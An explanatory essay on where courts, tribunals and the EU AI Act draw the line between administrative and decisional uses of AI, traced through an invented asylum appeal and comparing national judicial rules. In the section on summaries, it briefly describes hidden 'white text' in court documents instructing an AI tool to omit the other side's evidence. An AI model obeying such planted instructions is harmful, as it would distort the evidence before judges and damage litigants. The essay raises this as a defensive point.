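# Where institutions draw the line between administrative and decisional uses of AI

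## What separates an administrative use of AI from a decisional one?

Courts, tribunals and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of the work around a legal decision, such as transcribing hearings, sorting files, summarising documents and searching the law. Most also promise that a person will make the decision itself. That promise depends on distinguishing support tasks from decisional tasks. A support task, which institutions also call administrative, clerical or ancillary, prepares, organises or records a case and supposedly does not decide it. A decisional task is finding facts, weighing evidence, interpreting the law, applying it to the case, using discretion or determining the outcome. It belongs to the decision-maker, meaning the judge, tribunal member, arbitrator or official whom the law authorises to decide.

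The distinction matters more since the arrival of generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which produces new text or other content from an instruction. Older software could store a file or search it for a word, but a generative tool can summarise the file and, with a different instruction, write the judgment. All judges in England and Wales now have access to a secure version of Copilot, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). In its October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary committed itself to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making", though it is hard to define what counts as support.

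### One appeal in nine steps

K is an invented appellant who will appear in the published judgment only under that initial. She was a teacher and a union organiser, and she says the police in her country detained her twice for her union work. An official refused her asylum claim, and she has appealed to a tribunal. The judge has to determine whether she has a well-founded fear of persecution, which depends partly on her own account and partly on conditions in her country. The obvious weakness in her case is that she stayed at home for seven weeks after the second detention before she fled. At her asylum interview, she explained that she stayed because her father was in hospital (page 31 of the transcript).

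The first step is intake, when the tribunal registers the appeal and K's documents. An AI tool could extract names and dates from her form, translate her papers and file them under headings. The EU's asylum agency promotes remote registration and automated translation as ways to cut face-to-face time, according to Verfassungsblog's *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (2025). Other tools at this stage assess whether documents are genuine. In a parliamentary motion for AI pilots in asylum procedures, the Swiss liberal party, FDP (2025), counts better detection of document fraud among the routine tasks that AI could speed up. If such a tool flags K's union card as a probable forgery, the flag bears directly on whether a judge will believe her.

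Next the tribunal assigns the appeal to a judge. At this stage a tool could triage cases, sorting them by type, urgency, complexity or risk before anyone decides them. The UK's Ministry of Justice plans to test something similar in the criminal courts, using AI to identify cases ready for trial, as Scottish Legal News reported in *England*. A sorting mistake delays K's appeal. If some judges allow more appeals like hers than others do, it may also lead her to lose an appeal that another judge would have allowed.

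Interpreting and transcription come third. K speaks in her own language, and someone has to record what she says in the court's language. Machine translation could do some of the interpreting, and speech recognition could produce the transcript. English judges and officials are working on an in-house transcription tool.

The fourth step is a summary, which is attractive because asylum interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office, the UK ministry that makes the initial decisions on asylum claims, already has a tool for this that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In the pilot described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Specialists rejected 9% of the summaries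 as inaccurate or incomplete. Suppose a similar tool gives K's judge a one-page summary that accurately lists two detentions, a release and a departure seven weeks later, but leaves out the hospital.

The fifth step is a chronology, which puts the same events in date order. Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that English judges have piloted AI for this too. K's chronology has entries for her release and her departure, with nothing between them.

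The sixth step is legal research, for which the judge needs statutes, earlier cases and reports on K's country. A chat tool can find and summarize them, and the Home Office has one for its own country policy notes. The best-known danger is hallucination, a false or misleading output that reads like a true one, such as a citation to a case that no court decided.

The seventh step is a draft of the reasons. A partial example is TabeA, a project of the justice ministry in Lower Saxony, Germany, for a tool that drafts the statement of facts in asylum court cases. A generative tool could also draft the findings and the legal argument. Such a draft can influence the decision through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and through anchoring, the tendency of the first figure, draft or account a person sees to sway their later judgment. The presidents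 of Germany's higher regional courts warn in *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026) that a ready text anchors even a reader who distrusts the system, because departing from it feels like effort.

In the eighth step, the judge decides whether to believe K and whether to allow or dismiss the appeal. Software could score her credibility or recommend a result, but institutions reserve this step for a person more firmly than any other.

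Last, the tribunal publishes the judgment without K's name. Judges in England already use AI to suggest redactions. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI there, has said the tool finds combinations of details that might identify someone, which a person looking for names could miss. The appeal is over by this point, so an error can't change the result, but a detail left in the text could lead the police in K's country to her family.

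### Why the decision stays with a person

The most obvious reason is legal authority. Constitutions and statutes give the power to decide to a named office, and the office-holder cannot hand it to someone or something else that decides better. Uwe Berlit, a former presiding judge at Germany's Federal Administrative Court, argues in the administrative judges' journal BDVR (2025) that the German constitution entrusts judicial power to judges, meaning human beings. A robot judge would therefore require a constitutional amendment, even if it made clearly better decisions than the average judge and never grew tired or moody. In his view, accuracy is an empirical matter and cannot settle the normative question of who has the authority to decide. A related German guarantee, the right to one's "lawful judge", means that rules fixed in advance determine who hears a case. It bears on the second step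 of K's appeal as well as the eighth.

K also has a right to be heard, which entitles her to put her case to the person who will decide it and to answer what counts against her. If the judge's picture of her comes from a summary she has never seen, she cannot correct it. Asylum applicants in the UK are already in that position at the first stage. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a joint legal opinion commissioned by the British digital rights group Open Rights Group, found that the Home Office does not share the output of its AI tools with applicants and, as the lawyers understood it, does not even tell them the tools are used. Berlit mentions showing the parties an AI-generated statement of facts before the hearing as one possible check for the courts.

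Judges must also be independent, and not only from ministers and litigants. According to Berlit, AI is in practice another influence on judges, and the private firms that build or run the models can influence judges through it. This influence is also harder to notice than pressure from a court's own administration.

Finally, someone has to answer for errors. Judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for material that appears in their name, under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). The Canada Industrial Relations Board's *Policy Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Board* (2026) likewise holds the labour tribunal's members "fully responsible for their reasoning, conclusions and findings". A litigant can appeal against a judge's reasons, and a court system can discipline the judge, but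 neither remedy works against a language model.

Some of these reasons apply earlier in the nine steps than others. Authority and accountability concern the act of deciding, so a judge who signs the judgment satisfies them, at least on paper, whatever tools helped produce it. The right to be heard and judicial independence concern what actually influenced the judge, so under these principles an early summary may matter as much as an explicit recommendation. An institution that thinks mainly about authority and accountability will tend to count more uses of AI as administrative.

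A very strict line also has drawbacks. Berlit, who firmly opposes the robot judge, also thinks judges have a duty to use efficient tools that leave their independence intact, because people who wait too long for a judgment lose part of their legal protection. He adds that any fair account of AI's weaknesses should also cover the cognitive weaknesses of human judges.

### Four ways to draw the line

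The simplest method is to sort by type of task, as Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada does in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The strategy places triage and summaries among "administrative tasks not part of the decision-making process" and rates them low-risk. Tools that assess files or recommend options are medium-risk, and no tool may refuse an application or recommend refusal. Staff can follow a list like this without much thought, and auditors can check it. But two institutions can classify the same task differently. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, the country's refugee tribunal, prohibits its own people from using AI "when preparing and deciding cases", according to *IRB issues new practice notice on the use of AI in IRB proceedings* (2026). That would seem to include the summaries that the immigration department treats as administrative.

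A second method is to ignore the label and ask whether the outcome would have been the same without the tool. This is closest to what K herself would want to know, but it is difficult to apply because nobody sees the decision the judge would otherwise have made. The Home Office tried in its pilot, sampling decisions and finding that about the same proportion passed a quality check with the summary tool as without it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the specialists had removed the faulty 9% of summaries before any official could use them, so the pilot could not show how a bad summary affects a decision.

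Another way to draw the line is by what the human does. Alex Norris, a Home Office minister, did this in a parliamentary answer about the summary tool (Norris 2026, *Asylum*). He said officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim because it is designed to keep a "human in the loop" and is an aid to casework. Similarly, English judges must review and approve every AI output they use. But review can mean rereading 50 pages or glancing at one, and thorough review uses up the time the tool was meant to save. The Home Office's pilot summaries did not indicate where in the transcript a statement came from, and some officials said they saved little time for this reason.

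The last method classifies uses by what is at stake. Burges Salmon's *How does the UK judiciary perceive AI for judicial work*, a law firm's account of a focus group of judges, records a view that the human role may matter most in certain cases, such as those involving children. The group was also warier of using AI to set out the facts in lower courts than in appeal courts, where the facts are already settled. Under this method, a court might accept an AI draft about a parking fine but refuse one about K. The stakes are a good guide to how much care a task needs, but they don't reliably show which tasks are decisional, because a task such as redacting K's judgment can be dangerous without deciding anything.

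Applied to K's appeal, the methods disagree about the summary and the draft.

| Line drawn by | Summary of K's interview | Draft reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Administrative: it condenses a document | Decisional: it contains findings and applies the law |
| Effect on the result | Decisional, if the missing hospital explanation costs K the appeal | Administrative, if the judge had already settled the result and the grounds; decisional, if the draft shaped them |
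| What the human does | Administrative, if the judge also reads the transcript; decisional, if the summary takes its place | Administrative, if the judge tests each finding against the evidence; decisional, if the judge merely signs |
| What is at stake | Strictest checks or no AI at all, since an error could return K to persecution | The same for K, though a court might accept such a draft about a parking fine |

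A rule that classifies AI uses by task allows the summary but prohibits the draft. A rule based on their effect on the decision can do the opposite, because a judge who hears K and makes up their mind before asking for a draft has only saved some typing, while one who first learns about K from a one-page summary may adopt a view of her without realizing it.

### Clerical in form, decisive in effect

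The main difficulty is that a clerical task can determine the outcome of a case. The lawyers advising the Open Rights Group argue that both Home Office tools may filter out crucial information because they create new text for the official to consider, whereas an index would only point to the source. In K's appeal, for example, a summary could leave out the explanation for a seven-week delay, and the judge could conclude that a person in real fear of arrest would have left at once. K would then lose the appeal because of the AI tool's omission, even though the judge made the finding, applied the law and signed the decision, and no AI tool performed a decisional task.

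Some of this risk is old, since a human clerk might also have left out the hospital, and judges relied on clerks' notes long before there were computers. But Berlit argues that judges have learned how to discount the older sources. They know what weight to give a higher court or a reputable author, and after some years on the bench they sense when something is off. He argues that this experience is little help with material that an AI system has prepared.

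Even transcription, a more clerical task than summarizing, can affect a decision, because a family court may rely on a social worker's written account when it decides where a child will live. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported a warning that social workers' use of AI transcription is "impacting the integrity of written documents", with significant risks for family justice.

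## Which tasks do courts permit, and which do they reserve for judges?

England and Wales, Spain, New York and the Indian state of Kerala all let AI do clerical work such as transcription, even though a bad transcript can affect a case. All of them reserve the outcome for a judge. They disagree about the tasks in between, which in K's appeal are summarizing her interview, researching the law and drafting the reasons.

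In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary updated its guidance for judges, clerks and support staff in October 2025 and added the position statement a year later. Spain's governing council for judges, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, issued a binding text, *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) introduced an interim policy for all the state's judges and court employees. Those courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) attached ethical recommendations for judges to its annual report. Kerala's High Court adopted a policy for the state's district courts in 2025.

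| Task | England and Wales | Spain | New York | Kerala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Useful for meetings; pilots for other material | Allowed as auxiliary work | Less sensitive than substantive legal work | Approved tools only |
| Summary | Useful, but the judge must read the documents | Allowed for internal work if it decides nothing | Among AI's most valuable uses, subject to review | Approved tools, with verification |
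| Research | Not recommended, except as a reminder | Allowed | General-purpose tools unsuitable; AI features of legal databases usable with checks | Approved tools, with verification |
| Draft reasons | No specific rule in the guidance; AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | Allowed at the judge's request, with full personal review | General-purpose tools unsuitable; the advisory committee accepts delegated drafting | No AI for arriving at findings, reliefs or orders |
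| Result | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

### Where the rules agree

The Spanish council gives the fullest list of tasks reserved for judges: establishing the facts, choosing, interpreting and applying the law, ruling on the dispute and, where necessary, seeing that the ruling is carried out. Article 8 of its instruction prohibits judges from replacing, automating or delegating the decision, the assessment of facts or evidence, or the interpretation and application of the law. According to Scottish Legal News, the English position statement similarly prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. In Kerala, judges may not use AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment.

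New York's shorter rule requires judges and staff to ensure that AI tools are "never actually engaged in the decision-making tasks" that belong to a judge, but they must work out for themselves which tasks those are. Suppose a program scored K's credibility and the judge then formed their own view. In Spain, the score would almost certainly breach article 8, because the article's list includes assessing evidence and the article separately restricts profiling and risk assessment. New York's rule would prohibit the score if scoring a witness counts as a decision-making task, but not if it only gives the judge information.

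Other bodies take the same position on who should decide the outcome of a case. The US federal judiciary's 2025 interim guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) made "under user control" one of five principles in its 2018 charter on AI in courts. In December 2025, CEPEJ approved more detailed guidelines on generative AI, and UNESCO published its own guidelines for courts and tribunals.

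The ban isn't necessarily permanent, at least in England. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports Sir Colin Birss as saying that AI would need "some proper legislative basis" to make decisions in place of judges. Parliament could supply that, whereas Berlit thinks Germany would need a constitutional amendment.

The texts are less exact about clerical tasks than they look. The English guidance covers transcribing meetings, sorting emails and writing memoranda, but does not mention testimony. Pilots have tested transcription of other material. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's AI rules, Williams (2026), an employee of the state's courts, writes that New York's policy treats translation and transcription tools as ancillary and less sensitive than tools for substantive legal work. The Spanish instruction doesn't mention transcription,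 but it allows support for "auxiliary" tasks, which seems to cover it.

It is fairly reasonable to treat transcription as the easy case, because a transcript can be checked against the recording if the tribunal keeps one. Anyone can listen and hear whether a claimant said "hospital". But a recording can't settle whether a one-page summary should have mentioned the hospital, because that depends on what matters in her case, which is partly what the judge has to decide.

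### Summaries and the duty to read

In its guidance on AI, the English judiciary lists summarising large bodies of text first among the potentially useful tasks, separately from administrative tasks. It reminds judges to make sure that a summary is accurate, but they may not rely on the summary alone: "Judges must always read the underlying documents."

New York's court policy suggests that summarising may be among AI's most valuable uses, because a tool can give someone the highlights of material that would have taken an enormous amount of time to review. Users must still review AI content thoroughly and make sure it is accurate. If colleagues will rely on a summary, or the public will see it, someone must check it against the original, but the policy has no general requirement to read the original in full.

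This could decide K's appeal. A judge who checks every line of her summary against the transcript will find no mistake, because the problem is that the summary leaves out the hospital. Williams calls this an error of omission and argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal it, even in principle, because nothing in the text points to what is absent, so the only way to find it is to redo the work. That may be a little too strong, since a careful judge might wonder about the seven weeks and look for an explanation. But the judge would first have to suspect that something was missing, and many omissions give no reason to suspect it.

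A judge who follows the English rule reads page 31 of the transcript and learns about K's father. A duty to read therefore protects much better than a duty to check the summary. But it also removes much of the time the summary saves, which is presumably why New York doesn't impose one.

The English rule also has a weakness, because it doesn't tell judges whether to read the file before or after the summary. A judge who starts with the summary may think of K as a woman who waited seven weeks for no reason, and may then skim past page 31. Birss has suggested a better order, though in a speech and not in a rule. Rose reported him as saying that it was safe to use AI to summarise text that you were already familiar with. A judge could then read K's file before the hearing and use a summary three weeks later to refresh their memory or write the background section of the judgment. If the summary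 left out the hospital, the judge would have a fair chance of noticing.

Reading the documents also helps against deliberate interference. The English guidance describes "white text", such as white letters on a white page, which a computer can read but a person can't see. Someone could use it in a court document to hide an instruction to an AI tool, such as to leave out the other side's best evidence. A judge who read the documents wouldn't see the hidden instruction but would see the evidence.

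Spain's council instead allows judges to use AI for outlines, summaries and internal working drafts, as long as these have no decisional character and do not replace the judge's own writing of judgments. Its instruction requires "real, conscious and effective" human control over all AI use, but does not expressly require judges to read the file. K's summary has no decisional character on its face, because it contains no finding about her credibility and no recommendation. A judge could therefore reasonably class it as permitted without asking what it left out.

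Litigants have little way of knowing whether a judge has followed any of these rules. The English guidance states that judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, though one tax tribunal judge disclosed his use of AI in *Evans v HMRC*. By contrast, under a Caribbean Court of Justice practice direction described in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, court users should disclose their use of AI if the court asks, and explain how they confirmed that the output was accurate. Kerala's policy comes closest to making judges' use of AI checkable, since it requires courts to record each use and how a person verified the result. An appeal court could at least learn from that record that an AI summary existed.

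### Legal research

The three jurisdictions with the most detailed texts disagree more openly about research. The Spanish council lists it first among the permitted uses, including finding legislation, case law and academic writing. The English judiciary lists it under "tasks not recommended", while in New York, whether research is permitted depends on the product.

The English guidance objects that AI tools are a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify. They may help remind a judge of something the judge would recognise as correct, although the judge should still check the final material against an authoritative source. The reasons given mostly concern public chatbots, which produce likely sequences of words and do not look up answers in an authoritative database. Their account of the law is also often based heavily on American and historic material. The guidance resembles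 Birss's view of summaries in that both accept AI when the judge already knows enough to catch a mistake.

New York's courts treat general-purpose programs as unsuitable for legal research, even on a private system the courts control. A private system protects confidential information but does not prevent invented citations. Judges and staff may use the AI features of established legal research platforms if they verify the results independently. The Spanish council's rules depend more on who supplies the tool. For judicial work, judges may use only systems that the justice authorities or the council provide, and the council checks the quality of the authorities' systems. For preparation and study, a Spanish judge may also put a general legal question to an outside chatbot if all the information comes from open sources, but may never enter data from a case. The judge in an appeal like K's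 could ask what other countries' courts have written about delayed flight, but could not paste in her interview.

All three approaches deal better with invented cases than with missing ones. A judge can look up a citation in a minute and find that it doesn't exist, but a list of real cases doesn't show that a binding one is missing. Williams mentions a New York judge who called this a major problem in AI-generated court filings, which tend to ignore controlling decisions of the state's own appellate courts. A judge who relied on AI for research would run the same risk, without an opponent whose job is to point out the omission.

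The English position may also be hard to maintain. The Ministry of Justice plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants that analyse case material and conduct legal research, according to Scottish Legal News. The government therefore intends to test AI for legal research, which the judges' own guidance advises against. Judges don't have to follow the government's plan, because the judiciary is constitutionally independent and sets its own AI policies, as the justice minister Sarah Sackman acknowledged in a parliamentary answer (Sackman 2025, *Courts*). The plan and the guidance are also easier to reconcile than they seem, because most of the objection is about where the answers come from. A tool that searched an authoritative database and linked to each source would meet much of that objection. The tools judges have now may not, because the position statement requires approved tools to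 have web access disabled, and a chatbot without a connection to the web or a legal database can answer only from its training and whatever the judge gives it.

### Draft reasons

Spain has gone furthest in permitting computer-generated drafts. Royal Decree-law 6/2023 created a category of "assisted" acts, in which a computer system generates all or part of a draft that may serve as the basis or support for a judicial decision. The draft has no effect until the competent authority validates it. The decree-law distinguishes assisted acts from automated acts, which need no person in the individual case. Spain's justice authorities are developing projects that draft judgments, including one for the commercial courts, so the council was writing rules for tools that judges would soon have.

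Article 7 of the instruction attaches conditions to such drafts. The tool must come from the justice authorities or the council. It may produce a draft only when the judge wants one, and the judge must be able to change the text freely and completely. Before the draft can become a judgment, the judge must give it a "personal, complete and critical" review and validate it. The judge remains solely responsible for the result, and one who breaks the rules may face liability under the law that governs the judiciary. Drafting tools may also count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which would subject them to its strictest duties short of a ban.

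Requiring the judge to ask for the draft is sensible because it stops the software from automatically putting a proposed judgment in every file. However, the instruction doesn't require the judge to read the file or decide the case before asking. In an appeal like K's, a Spanish judge could request a draft on the first morning, read in it that K's seven-week delay undermines her account, then review the whole text critically, and still comply with article 7 on paper.

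Article 8 might still apply to them, because it also prohibits the use of AI results that "directly or indirectly" condition the judge's independence or freedom of judgment. This probably means that a judge must stay free to reject the draft. The council can't have meant to prohibit every draft that influences a judge, since any ready-made text has some influence on the person who edits it, and article 7 allows drafts. But inspectors, and sometimes judges themselves, will find it difficult to establish whether a judge was really free to reject a draft they accepted. Enforcement will therefore probably depend on facts about the steps in article 7, such as who supplied the tool and whether the judge asked for the draft.

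Under the Spanish scheme, judges may not delegate the assessment of evidence, yet a full draft judgment written by software contains one. The decree-law deals with this by giving the draft no legal status. If the software writes "the appellant's account is not credible," that sentence becomes a finding only when the judge validates it. This settles who has authority over the finding and who is responsible for it, but not whether the judge or the software came up with it.

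New York's advisory committee reached a similar position in simpler terms. According to Williams's summary of its recommendations, a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should independently validate the output before relying on it. Law clerks have long written first drafts of opinions for American judges, often enough that the committee could hardly have objected to delegated drafting in itself.

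The formula works well if the judge has decided everything before drafting starts, but people don't always know what they think until they write. A judge may be confident that K is lying, try to explain why, discover that the explanation depends on the seven weeks, and go back to the transcript. If a program writes the explanation, it will probably produce something fluent, and the judge loses that chance to discover a flaw in the reasoning. Deciding the outcome first doesn't fully solve this, because the judge must also decide the reasons.

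New York judges had few suitable tools for legal drafting when the interim policy took effect. The policy lists first drafts as something generative AI can help with, but its examples are policy memos, letters, speeches and job descriptions. It treats general-purpose programs as unsuitable for legal writing. The attached list of approved products consisted of Microsoft's Azure services and Copilot, the free version of ChatGPT, a coding assistant and a translation program, none of which is a specialist tool for legal drafting. Under the policy, approval means that a product is technologically safe, not that it is necessarily suitable for a particular task. A judge who sees Copilot on the list could easily miss that distinction.

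English judges have less guidance on using AI to draft judgments. The October 2025 guidance contains no rule about it, but advises against using AI for legal analysis on the ground that "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This objection concerns the quality of public tools, so it will lose force as they improve. It also never clearly applied to the private version of Copilot that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) had introduced on judges' devices in its April guidance. The position statement provides a firmer basis, because a tool that displaces the judge's reasoning breaks the rule however good the tool's reasoning is. But it is hard to tell whether a draft has displaced the judge's reasoning or only recorded it.

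Kerala's wording is the strictest of the four, but like the others it leaves some room for interpretation. It bars judges from using AI to *arrive at* findings, reliefs, orders or judgments, so a judge who had already reached every finding and wanted help with the grammar could argue that the ban doesn't apply. Brazil's Resolution 615/2025, by contrast, classes tools that produce supporting text for judicial decisions as low-risk, provided that the judge supervises the work, gives the instructions and settles the final version. Tools that assess evidence or reach conclusions on how the law applies to the facts are high-risk. In its 2025 report, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, focused on tools for working through written submissions, searching case law and helping with drafting.

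These rules reflect different concerns about the same three tasks. The English judiciary mostly asks whether the judge knows enough to catch an error, so it is wary of using AI for research but relaxed about summaries of documents the judge has read. The Spanish council accepts even a complete draft, as long as a judge takes charge of the final text. New York's courts focus on whether particular products are reliable. A summary that a judge reads instead of the file fails the English test but might pass the other two.

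### Rules for staff and rules for judges

California's rules on generative AI in courts depend on the role of the person using it. Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, which the state's Judicial Council adopted in 2025, requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use. The rule covers court staff in all their work and judges outside their adjudicative role. An advisory companion text, Standard 10.80, covers judges when they adjudicate. The two have much the same content, including protecting confidential information and correcting errors, but only the rule is binding.

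Judicial independence is the most plausible explanation for the split. The Judicial Council makes policy for court administration, and it can tell court employees which software to use without much controversy. Telling a judge how to prepare a decision comes closer to interfering with the decision. Judges still have duties without binding AI rules, because a code of judicial ethics governs how they decide cases.

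Rather strangely, though, California has its firmest rules where a mistake is least likely to change the result. A binding rule applies if a clerk summarises a file to help schedule a hearing, but only the advisory standard applies if a judge makes the same summary with the same program to decide the case. But the same document can be administrative for one user and adjudicative for another, so California avoids having to decide whether a summary is administrative by nature, which has caused trouble elsewhere.

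In Spain, judicial independence can also be an argument for binding rules. Ministries and regional governments supply much of the software that judges use, and a government could influence judgments through a drafting tool without contacting a judge. The council therefore insists on auditing those systems itself. Its instruction also restricts judges, but it comes from the judiciary's governing body, not the executive.

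### What judges do with AI

The best figures on actual use come from the US federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 502 of 1,738 judges, taking the same proportion of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal court judges. They emailed a five-minute survey in December 2025, and 112 judges responded. Most had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but 38.4% had never used any, and only 22.4% used one daily or weekly.

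Legal research was by far the most common use, with 30.0% of judges reporting that they used AI for it themselves and 39.8% reporting that others in their chambers did. Reviewing documents came second, at 15.5% and 16.7%. So American judges use AI most for a task that the English judiciary advises against. They may be using better tools than those the English guidance was written for, since they were more likely to use products designed for legal work, such as Westlaw's AI research features, than general chatbots. That fits New York's distinction between types of product quite well, although New York's policy applies to state judges and not to the judges surveyed.

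The numbers are rough. The response rate was 22.3%, and with 112 answers, sampling error alone is about nine percentage points in either direction. Only six appeal court judges replied. Judges with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer, and some may not have wanted to admit using it, so the direction of any bias is hard to know. The survey also measured how often judges used a tool and for what, which is weak evidence of whether the tool affected a decision. A judge who uses AI for research once a month might be checking a citation they already know or relying on it for the main point in a difficult case.

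About a third of these judges allow or encourage AI in their chambers, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without prohibiting it, and 24.1% have no official policy. Two litigants in the same federal courthouse could therefore have their cases prepared quite differently. Of the judges surveyed, 45.5% said court administrators had not provided AI training, and another 15.7% weren't sure. Under New York's policy, by contrast, judges and employees must complete an initial course before using generative AI for court work.

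England has published more about what its judges are trying with AI than about how often they use it. The pilots have covered summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies, document analysis, plain-language writing and administrative work. According to Rose, they also tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking the output needed. A steering group under the lead AI judge must now assess new tools and uses before they can go ahead. Document analysis is the vaguest of the piloted tasks. It could mean finding every mention of a date or identifying contradictions in a witness's evidence, which is a large part of deciding whether to believe the witness.

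Birss has said that he and some other judges ask AI to check judgments for internal inconsistencies, a use that fits awkwardly into all these categories. "It's actually quite good at that," he said, adding that it could be quite annoying. He doesn't trust AI, and thinks people can use it safely as long as they remember not to trust it.

Checking whether a judge's reasons contradict each other is legal analysis in the ordinary sense, and it can change a judgment. It is still less worrying than having AI draft the judgment, because the judge has reasoned first and the tool can only flag problems with that reasoning. Suppose K's judge writes in one paragraph that K's father was in hospital when she was released, and in another that she has given no explanation for staying. A consistency check should find the conflict, and the judge would have to reconsider the seven weeks. But if the judge relied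 on the summary and never learned about the hospital, the check would not find the omission, because the judgment would be consistent.

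## How does the EU AI Act turn the line into a legal test?

The court policies above set out what judges may do with a tool. Under the EU AI Act, the provider (the company or public body that develops the tool) must determine whether it is a high-risk system before any judge uses it. For a tool meant for courts, this depends largely on whether it helps judges decide cases or only helps with administrative work.

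The Act's wording on this is short and dense. Most of the detail comes from the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it reads the Act and classifies dozens of example tools. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the national authorities that enforce the Act will start from the Commission's reading, so a provider who departs from it will need written reasons.

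### From Annex III to the exceptions

Annex III of the Act is a closed list of high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 8(a) covers tools intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar tools for arbitration and other out-of-court procedures that bind the parties. An independent tribunal hearing an appeal like K's would normally count as a judicial authority if it sat in an EU country. Bodies that manage the courts without deciding cases do not count. K's lawyers do not count either, so they could use a program to analyse her evidence without bringing it under point 8(a).

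Because "and" joins the two activities, a provider could argue that a tool must help with both. The European Commission reads them as alternatives, reasoning that either one matters greatly to the individual decision. This makes the category much wider, since it would then cover a program that interprets K's evidence but never applies the legal test for persecution. The literal reading would exclude that program. The Commission's reading suits the purpose of the rule better, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "and", and the Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the point.

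The exclusion for clerical work comes from recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, which keeps "purely ancillary administrative activities" out of the high-risk category if they don't affect how courts do justice in the individual case. Its examples include anonymising judgments and communication between staff. This test combines two of the methods described earlier, type of task and effect on the result. A bad transcript of K's testimony would fail it because, although transcription is clerical, the errors would affect the case.

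A tool that does fall under point 8(a) can still escape through Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter. It has four exceptions:

- (a) The tool performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing K's papers under fixed headings or spotting duplicates. A tool that also labels papers "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify.
- (b) It improves the result of finished human work, for example by tidying the language of a judgment. It may refine the result but not arrive at a materially different one.
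- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, after a person has completed the assessment. Its output may prompt a second look, but it may not replace or influence the assessment without proper human review.
- (d) It performs a preparatory task before the assessment begins, such as indexing or searching files. General background information qualifies, but a recommendation or evaluation of the particular case does not.

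A tool needs to meet only one exception, and the provider does not have to assess its risk separately. However, the Commission wants providers to interpret all four exceptions narrowly, in light of Article 6(3)'s opening condition that the tool must not materially influence the outcome of the decision. Under Recital 53, this means the tool has no impact on the substance of the decision, and thereby on its outcome, which is a very demanding condition if taken seriously.

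A tool that profiles people cannot use any of the four exceptions. The Act borrows its definition from EU data protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. A program that scored K's credibility would therefore be high-risk even if its provider described the score as preparatory. Sorting appellants by age would not necessarily be profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgment about them. The rule also protects people other than the parties. Software that reports a change in a tribunal's finished decisions on delayed flights could use exception (c), but it would lose the exception if it evaluated the individual judges, because that would be profiling them. The rule applies only to tools already on the Annex III list, and profiling does not itself put a tool on that list.

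Human review makes very little difference to whether a tool counts as high-risk. The Commission gives it no weight in deciding whether a tool falls under Annex III, because review cannot change what the tool is for. Under the filter, human involvement can help show that a task really is procedural or preparatory, but a provider can't exempt a tool simply by requiring someone to check its output. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if promising oversight let a provider avoid that classification. The British minister's defence of the Home Office summary tool, that it keeps a human in the loop, would therefore not be enough under the Act.

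### How the Commission sorts court tools

The examples in the draft guidelines also appear on the European Commission's web page *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. These are the ones closest to the steps in K's appeal.

| Tool | Classification | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing hearings | Outside the category | Technical recording without analysis |
| Assigning cases by specialisation, workload or holidays | Outside | Ancillary administration |
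| Building chronologies and searching evidence | Outside | Organises facts without evaluating them |
| Sorting new claims by type of case | Inside but exempt | Narrow procedural and preparatory |
| Searching published case law and summarising the results | Inside but exempt | Narrow procedural |
| Improving the style of a judge's text | Doubtful, but exempt in any event | Improves finished human work |
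| Checking a finished draft for factual questions it misses | Inside but exempt | Improves finished human work |
| Selecting precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk | Helps apply the law to the facts |
| Drafting judgments, including in small claims | High-risk | Helps with both activities in point 8(a) |

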